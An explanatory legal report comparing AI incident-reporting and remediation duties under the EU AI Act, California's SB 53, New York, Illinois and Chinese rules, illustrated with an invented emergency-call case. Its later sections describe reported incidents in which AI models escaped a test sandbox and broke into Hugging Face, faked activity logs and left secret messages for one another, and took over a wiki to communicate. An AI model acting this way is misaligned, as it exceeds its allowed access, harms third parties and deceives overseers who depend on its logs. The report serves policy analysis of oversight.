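# Duties of AI developers and service providers after a safety incident

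## The laws, the parties and the order of duties after an incident

When an AI system harms someone, or nearly does, the law may require the companies behind it to stop the problem, tell other companies and the authorities, warn the system's users, and find and fix the cause. Such duties are new for AI, though makers of cars, medicines and medical devices have had them for decades. China's first rules specifically on generative AI date from 2023, the European Union's AI Act from 2024, and California's law on the most powerful models from 2025. Two more American state laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

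"Safety incident" here means an event involving an AI system that causes harm or could have done so. The statutes define narrower categories, such as "serious incident" in the AI Act and "critical safety incident" in the American state laws, and a company's legal duties usually depend on whether an event fits one of them.

The two kinds of company that matter most are developers, which build or train AI models or systems, and service providers, which offer AI products or services to users, whether or not they built the model inside. OpenAI is both, since it trains its GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them. Many service providers, though, license a model from another company. When something goes wrong, the service provider receives the complaints but usually cannot inspect or retrain the model. The developer can do both, but it may not know how its customers use the model or whom a fault has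 hurt.

### Five duties

In rough order, the duties are these:

1. Contain the problem, for example by suspending the service, going back to an earlier version of the model or blocking the outputs that do the damage.
2. Tell the other companies in the chain, so that the developer learns of a fault its customer has found, and other customers learn of it before it reaches their own users.
3. Report to a public authority, usually within a fixed number of hours or days.
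4. Warn users, who may need to stop relying on the system or undo something it did.
5. Investigate the cause and correct it.

In practice, these duties can overlap or come in a different order. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, for instance, a company must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The company therefore has to do some investigating before it reports, even though the article puts the full investigation after the report. It may also have to report while it is still trying to contain the problem.

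Few laws impose all five duties. The American state laws mostly concern the report to an authority. The AI Act covers more of the duties, but spreads them over several articles that start to apply on different dates. Article 34 of a model AI law sets out the fullest sequence in one place, but the model law has no legal force. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, wrote it in 2023.

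Article 34 of the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), in DigiChina's English translation, requires a developer to immediately take remedial measures and notify service providers when a security incident occurs. The service providers must respond to the incident, inform users and report to the responsible government body, but they need not inform users if their measures effectively prevent harm. A service provider that discovers an incident or a security defect must notify the developer, which must immediately evaluate the problem. If the evaluation traces the problem to the research and development stage, the developer must alert the other service providers and suspend or take down the product until it has solved the problem. The service providers that receive the alert must then act to control the risk, even if their own users have not been affected.

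Article 34 covers more in a single provision than any binding law discussed here. It is therefore a useful benchmark for the binding rules, although it has never been binding itself.

### The European Union

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act covers companies that put an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

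High-risk systems come in two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and the sorting of emergency calls. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the member state where it happened. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

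On paper, the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. A few days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, largely because the technical standards and national regulators that companies would need were not ready. This law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It sets no new date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 73.

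Article 73 probably binds nobody in practice yet. The duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Even if a system on the Annex III list already counts as high-risk, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act as a whole to a high-risk system that reached the market before the new Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A product on sale today is therefore outside Article 73 for now, and it could stay outside for years if its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

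The EU institutions have not stated this reading explicitly, but their other statements fit it. The European Commission's press release on the August 2026 milestone, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the postponement as covering "the rules on high-risk AI systems" in general and makes no exception for incident reports. An earlier announcement, the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), gave August 2026 as the start of Article 73, but at that time the high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start on the same day. The final version of that guidance had still not appeared in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, although Article 73 had set a deadline of August 2025.

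The postponement also delays some of the duties related to the report. Under Section 3 of Chapter III, the provider has to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the Act's requirements and inform the companies that distribute and use it, and the deployer has to alert the provider after a serious incident. So even on the strictest reading of the dates, under which Article 73 already applies, EU law requires providers to report serious incidents but does not yet require deployers to alert providers to them.

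The rules are clearer for the most capable models, which the EU AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order measures and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

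A Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains the requirements of Article 55 in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its obligations. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In late 2026, the AI Act's incident rules are in effect for developers of the largest models, while companies that build high-risk products on those models have another year or more before their rules apply.

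### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws have a similar structure. Each requires every "frontier developer", whatever its size, to report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

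California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. As of early December 2026, it is the only one in operation. Developers ordinarily have 15 days to report an incident in California, compared with 72 hours in the other two states (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

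New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, and the legislature revised it in 2026 to resemble California's law. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the Act's reporting duty takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not have to report incidents to New York under the Act before then.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law goes beyond the laws it was modelled on mainly by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty to report incidents should start on 1 January 2027. The law as a whole takes effect that day, according to Latham & Watkins, and the incident-reporting section of the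 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date. The duties to publish a risk plan and to undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028, which is the date that summaries of the law tend to put first.

These laws are narrow compared with the five duties. The incident sections in New York and Illinois require a report to the state and, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a faster disclosure to an authority such as the police. Neither these sections nor California's law requires developers to warn users or tell the companies that license the model. Containment is required only indirectly, because a large frontier developer's risk plan must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must then follow its own plan.

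The laws also place no reporting duty on service providers that build products on someone else's model and train no frontier model of their own, even if the harm occurs in their products. The federal government has not imposed such a duty either. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins note. If a stricter federal regime is adopted and New York or Illinois approves it as equivalent, a developer can meet its duties in that state by following the federal rules.

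### China's binding rules and the scholars' drafts

China regulates AI through separate measures rather than a single AI statute. The most relevant to AI products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, but not companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. When a service provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. The trigger for these duties is unlawful content rather than physical injury or a wrong decision.

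The Cybersecurity Law is older and broader, and has applied since June 2017. An amended version, with a new article on AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires companies that run networks to have emergency plans, and to take remedial measures and report when a cybersecurity incident occurs. Suppliers of network products and services who discover a security defect must also fix it, inform users and report it. Since 1 November 2025, separate national measures have governed how network operators report cybersecurity incidents. These rules apply to AI companies because they run networks and sell software. They are harder to apply when an AI system works as built, on a secure server, but still gives someone a harmful answer.

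The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no official draft was published in either year. The council left the law out of its 2025 plan. Since then, the clearest legislative step has been the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but does not set out a sequence of duties for companies after an incident.

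Academics have also written two drafts, which people outside China sometimes mistake for government bills. One is the Model Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the source of Article 34. It first appeared in August 2023, and revised versions followed in 2024 and 2025. The other is the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, by a separate group of legal academics that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both are non-binding proposals, and neither is a reliable forecast of what Beijing will enact. DigiChina describes the Model Law as an unofficial scholars' draft, and its commencement date is still blank.

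They are useful because they draw on expert knowledge of Chinese regulatory practice and contain answers to questions that the binding rules leave open, such as who must tell whom when the developer and the service provider are different companies.

### Who counts as a "provider"

The word "provider" often causes confusion in this field. Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition. The provider can be the company that trained the model or a company that bought the model in and sells a product under its own brand. In this report, "AI Act provider" has the EU meaning, and "service provider" always means the company that offers the product or service to users.

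The Model Law instead distinguishes "researchers and developers", who design algorithms and train models, from "providers", who supply AI commercially or to the public. A developer that licenses its model for money seems to fit both definitions. China's binding rules on generative AI have only one category, "provider", which includes companies that offer their models through a programming interface, the connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model.

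EU law and the American state laws use "deploy" differently. Under EU law, a deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity, such as a hospital or a bank. Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others.

| Term used here | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | China's generative AI rules | Model Law (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
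| Developer | "Provider", if it markets the model or system under its own name | "Frontier developer", if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; otherwise not covered | "Provider", if it offers the model to the public, including through a programming interface | "Researcher and developer" |
| Service provider | "Provider" if it sells the product under its own name; "deployer" if it only uses another company's system | Not covered, unless it is also a frontier developer | "Provider" | "Provider" |
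| AI Act provider | "Provider" | "Frontier developer", for the largest models only | "Provider", if it serves the public | "Researcher and developer", "provider" or both |
| Deployer | "Deployer" | No such category; "deploy" is what a developer does on release | "User", or "provider" if it passes the service on to the public | "User", or "provider" if it passes the service on |
| User | "Deployer" if the use is professional; otherwise no separate category | The word appears without a definition | "User" | "User" |

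The table omits "affected persons", the term used here for people whom an AI system harms or puts at risk even though they never used it, such as a job applicant whom a screening program rejects. The omission matters because a duty to warn users does not necessarily extend to them.

### The emergency-call case

The following sections use one invented case as an example. A developer trains a general-purpose AI model and licenses it to two service providers. The first service provider uses the model in a product that ranks emergency calls by urgency. An emergency call centre uses this product to decide which callers to help first.

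The developer then updates the model, and the product begins to rank urgent calls in one dialect too low. A caller who speaks that dialect waits too long for help and suffers serious harm. The caller has never used the product or had dealings with the companies behind it.

The second service provider uses the same model in a product of its own. It has seen no harm yet.

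## Which events count as reportable incidents

Whether anyone has to report the harm to the caller depends on how the relevant law defines an incident. The EU definition is based on harm, and an ordinary software fault can meet it. The American state laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes involving the most powerful models, but they also cover one kind of dangerous model behaviour even when nobody is hurt.

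### Four harms in the EU definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

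The Act leaves much of this vocabulary undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticized, according to DLA Piper (2025). The most detailed explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025. The final version could differ, and the draft covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, but it is still the best indication of how regulators will interpret the definition.

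The Commission sets a fairly low threshold for harm to health. Life-threatening injuries count, but so do temporary impairment of a bodily function, a stay in hospital, and a longer stay than the patient would otherwise have needed. A psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the permanent loss of records such as patient data, and damage that requires physical rebuilding. A one-day blackout that leaves the grid intact would probably not qualify under this heading, however many homes lost power, but it would qualify under the first heading if somebody died as a result.

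The Commission would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The definition omits the word "serious" for this type of harm alone, but the Commission rejects the literal reading, under which any breach of EU anti-discrimination or data protection law caused by an AI system would be reportable. One of its examples of a reportable incident, which need not involve physical injury, is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

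In the Commission's view, damage to property is serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. For environmental damage, the draft draws on existing EU laws, which consider how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

### The causal link

The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include ordinary faults such as misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Such a fault is a serious incident when it is connected to one of the four harms.

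Under the draft's "but-for" test, a fault is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. Article 73 requires the provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, even without proof.

"Indirectly" means that a fault in an AI system can lead to harm through a human decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The misclassification still counts as a cause, even though the doctor made the decision. In another example, a bank refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system has wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

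The draft also limits the causal link to harm that arises when people use the system as intended or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. It excludes harm from a user's unexpected error. Companies and regulators will probably argue about this boundary, because a professional who accepts a wrong output without checking it has arguably made an error too. The medical examples suggest that ordinary reliance on the system does not break the causal link.

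### Critical safety incidents in the American state laws

California's SB 53 uses a closed list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the bill passed, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
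2. **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

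The second and fourth limbs depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Second, the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

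The definition in *California SB 53* (2025) excludes risks from information that the public can already find in a similar form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal government activity, and risks of harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The list sets no minimum severity for bodily injury. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if one person suffers a minor injury, but probably need not if the model destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer. This is partly the result of late changes to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators restricted some categories to events that result in actual harm, to meet opponents' concerns.

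*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law define "critical safety incident" in the same words as California's law, so any flaw in California's definition will also be in theirs. From 1 January 2027, developers will have less time to report in New York and Illinois than in California, but the test of what to report will be the same.

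### The Chinese drafts

The Scholars' Draft of 2024 requires reports of "major" incidents but does not define "major". It gives no threshold for casualties or financial loss, and no list of qualifying events. A regulator could later define the term in detailed rules and adjust them as the technology changes. Until then, each company would have to decide for itself which incidents are major, and a company that would rather not report would have a reason to set the threshold high.

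Article 34 of the Model Law has no severity threshold. Its duty to notify the developer also covers security defects that have not yet caused an incident, so the company that can fix the problem learns of it, though the government may not.

### Harm, dangerous events and near misses

These definitions reflect three different ideas of what should trigger a report: actual harm, a dangerous event regardless of its outcome, and a near miss.

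Article 3(49) and most of SB 53 require actual harm. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died or a building has burned down, even when it cannot yet tell why. In the broad EU version, a harm requirement also covers mundane faults that legislators would not have thought to list. But somebody has to trace the harm back to the AI system, which is difficult when the system only advised a human. Reports also arrive only after the harm has occurred. As Arnold and Llerena point out, if companies report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government learns little that it would not have known anyway.

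A law can instead name dangerous events and require a report whatever their result. The theft of a model's weights is a natural candidate, because the thief may not use them for months. SB 53's deception provision comes closest among the binding AI laws discussed here, since it does not require anyone to have been hurt, but the deception must also meet the condition about catastrophic risk. A list of dangerous events gives earlier warning than a rule that requires harm, but it misses dangers that its drafters did not foresee. It may also use terms, such as "loss of control", that are hard to apply to software.

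A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, perhaps because an employee noticed in time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard" rather than an "AI incident". The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, already requires companies in essential sectors to report incidents that have caused severe operational disruption or are capable of causing it. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act does not include a comparable trigger for potential harm.

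Requiring companies to report near misses would capture the most incidents and reveal faults in time to correct them. But the number of reports would be hard to manage, because almost any mistake by a system that sorts emergency calls, for example, could have hurt someone. The law would need a way to separate serious near misses from routine errors. Companies would also have to judge what might have happened, which is harder than establishing what did happen.

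### The emergency-call case under both definitions

In the invented case, the caller's injury fits the EU definition well. The AI Act lists the sorting of emergency calls as a high-risk use, the update made the system less accurate for one dialect, and the caller suffered serious harm to health. The call centre's staff decided whom to help first, but they relied on the wrong ranking, much like the doctor in the Commission's example.

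The causal link exists if a correct ranking would probably have brought help in time to prevent or reduce the injury, but not if the caller would have suffered the same injury anyway. The rights heading might also apply, since the product now disadvantages everyone who speaks the dialect. That would depend on the scale of the problem and on whether the disadvantage breaches EU anti-discrimination rules.

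The event is therefore a serious incident, although probably nobody has to report it under Article 73 until the postponed high-risk rules apply. If the underlying model has systemic risk, its developer may already have to report the incident under Article 55.

The incident is almost certainly not reportable in California, even if the developer is a frontier developer. Nobody gained unauthorized access to the model's weights, the model did not deceive anyone, and one injury is far below the catastrophic threshold. Loss of control is the only category that might apply, because the statute sets no minimum number of victims for it. But a faulty model that ranks calls badly after an update is still under its developer's control, and the developer can withdraw the update at any time.

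More victims would not change this. Even if 60 callers died, a bad ranking is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control, so the deaths would not result from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A few variations on the case show how far apart the two definitions are:

| What happens | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One caller waits too long and suffers serious harm | Serious incident | Not reportable |
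| Sixty callers die because of the same fault | Serious incident | Probably not reportable |
| A call handler notices the wrong ranking and sends help in time | Not a serious incident, unless the fault breaches fundamental rights on a large scale | Not reportable |
| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but nobody suffers harm | Not a serious incident | Critical safety incident |

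The answers are reversed in the last row. Neither law is stricter in every case, so a company that follows both cannot apply only the stricter one.

### The Hugging Face breach

A real incident has tested the definitions. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

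OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research prototype. They got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

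The intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI later said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

California did not treat the breach as reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's four categories of reportable incident show why, though one is less clear than the others.

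**Compromised weights.** According to OpenAI, the models were trying to get test answers, not the weights of a frontier model. Even a theft of weights would have counted only if it had led to death or bodily injury.

**Catastrophic harm.** The models' conduct fits the definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was too small to qualify. Nobody died, and the known damage is nowhere near $1 billion.

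**Loss of control.** SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This incident caused neither, so it does not qualify under this category, even though OpenAI lost control of its models in the everyday sense.

**Deception** is the only part of the definition that leaves room for argument, and it has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena went through them in July. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They noted that public information did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

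More evidence on that point came out in late August, after the hearing, in a report by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had given the two AI safety research organisations limited access to investigate. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer than finding a clever route to a test answer is.

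The deception limb also requires that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. This exclusion applies only to that limb, and only where the evaluation is meant to produce the behaviour in question. News reports sometimes describe it more broadly, as a general exemption for testing, and KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

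The last condition, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arguably, a model that can break into a real company without instructions has demonstrated such an increase. Arnold and Llerena are doubtful, because most improvements in AI capabilities raise the potential consequences of a model's actions, and this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. California's conclusion is secure on three limbs. It is also defensible on the fourth, though the evidence of faked logs makes that a closer call than it was at the hearing.

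### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act required it to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents of this kind. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

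The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Even a broad reading of the exemption might not cover everything the two models did, because OpenAI has described only one of them as pre-release.

A break-in is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49), although it may lead to one, such as serious damage to property. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses break-ins more directly. It has a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

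The wiki case in that article is harder still. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted against their developer's intentions. Nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but TNW found no clear reporting deadline for unintended behaviour without concrete consequences. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

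### Whether to widen the trigger

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have had a broader law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished.

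A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident to the state. There is a reasonable case for this. An agency with few AI specialists can miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, and companies can more easily follow a rule that depends on facts they can check. The European Commission defends its narrow reading of the rights heading on similar grounds, arguing that without a filter, authorities would receive information about incidents that require no action from them.

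These arguments are stronger against a rule that covers every malfunction than against one that covers a break-in at another company. SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models, so few companies could flood the agency with reports. The deception limb is also less clear than the defence suggests, because a developer may need a long investigation to decide whether its model deceived it and whether the deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring these answers before a report, since the purpose of a report is to produce the information needed to reach them.

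One proposal would make the theft of a model and the loss of control over one reportable even if nobody is hurt. Other events would be reportable if they were likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Because this standard would be vague on its own, a regulator would have the power to define and revise the categories. A wide category of events would require brief reports, and only a narrow one would require more demanding disclosures. Companies would also have more time to report events that need no emergency response, so that they can deal with the problem first.

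In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI also called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

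The proposed duty to monitor would address a problem that a wider definition alone cannot solve, because a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the wiki takeover. But unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and still not have to tell the state. The proposal could also suit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warned that competitors may be less able to absorb the cost of such rules.

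Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It may change how agencies prepare for incidents, but a governor cannot change a statutory definition by order, so the four parts of SB 53's definition remain the same. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

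SB 53 does not require anyone to review its definition of "critical safety incident", although Newsom's office says the law "was designed to be updated". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to that of "critical safety incident", according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature can still amend the incident definition whenever it chooses. New York requires a broader review. From 2028, the responsible office must publish an annual report with any recommended updates to the whole article, according to the New York State Senate. Those updates could include changes to which incidents must be reported.

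## Stopping the harm: immediate remediation

A faulty system can go on hurting people while its developers work out whether they have to report the fault. Several laws and drafts therefore require companies to act on the system itself, using terms such as "remedial measures" or "corrective action". They mostly let the company choose the measure. The choice depends on how great the danger is and who controls the part that has to change.

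### From a warning to a recall

The main measures, from mildest to strongest, would look like this in the emergency-call case:

| Measure | In the emergency-call case | Who is able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning operators | Call handlers learn that the rankings are unreliable for one dialect | Usually the service provider, which knows its customers |
| Restricting a function | The product stops ranking calls but still transcribes them | The service provider; the developer can also block some outputs of the model |
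| Returning to an earlier version | The product runs on the model as it was before the update | The developer, or the service provider if the developer still offers the old version |
| Retraining | Further training corrects how the model handles the dialect | The developer; a service provider only if it holds the weights or the developer sells a retraining service |
| Suspending the service | The call centre sorts calls by hand | The call centre, the service provider, or the developer by cutting off access |
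| Withdrawal | No further call centre can obtain the product | The service provider and its distributors |
| Recall | Call centres that already have the product stop using it or return it | The service provider, alone if it hosts the product, otherwise with its customers' help |

A warning is quick but would do little here, because the handlers use the ranking to decide which call to answer first and may not know which callers speak the dialect until they answer. Switching off the ranking for that dialect alone has a similar weakness, because the product would first have to detect the dialect reliably.

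Returning to the earlier version is often the fastest real repair, if the developer has kept it and the rest of the product still works with it. It also brings back any problems the update had fixed, including security flaws. A service provider can prepare by tying its product to one version of the model and testing each update before switching. It cannot do this if the developer replaces the model without changing its name.

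Retraining is slower, and a model that improves on one dialect may get worse at something else. Retraining is therefore better suited to a lasting correction after a quicker measure has removed the danger.

Suspending the product stops the fault at once, but can itself be dangerous if the call centre has too few staff to manage without it. StandICT.eu's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, a discussion text on standards, recommends that organisations rehearse recalls and decide in advance which events, such as performance anomalies or user complaints, should prompt them to consider one.

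### Why nobody can recall released weights

A recall works only while someone controls the copies or can find them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. If it has licensed the weights to a few companies, it knows whom to contact and may have contracts that oblige them to respond.

If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without further contact with the developer. The developer can delete its download page, publish a corrected version and ask other websites to remove the old one. But it cannot delete or correct the copies people have already made, nobody has a complete list of them, and somebody who wants the dangerous behaviour has no reason to install the correction. People also modify published models and release the results under new names, so a fault can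 survive in models the original developer has never heard of.

EU law acknowledges the problem in only one narrow context, the 2026 amending law's ban on certain AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. When people get around a system's safeguards, a recital on that ban calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source release as an example. For high-risk systems in general, the Act has only the flexible phrase "as appropriate". With open weights, an effective remedy will usually have to come from the service providers and deployers that run the copies.

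### The duty to correct in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 20* places the AI Act's main repair duty for high-risk systems on the AI Act provider, here the first service provider. If this provider has reason to consider that its system does not meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

The duty applies when a system breaches the Act's requirements, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It can begin before an incident, but it does not cover every incident, since a system can meet all the requirements and still injure someone. The emergency-call product probably breaches the requirement that high-risk systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, because it sends urgent calls to the back of the queue. If a non-compliant system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate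 the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem.

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action, even if the system complied with the Act. The article does not prescribe a particular measure. The provider must also cooperate with the authorities, and the European Commission's draft guidance would give companies no more than 24 hours to respond to them.

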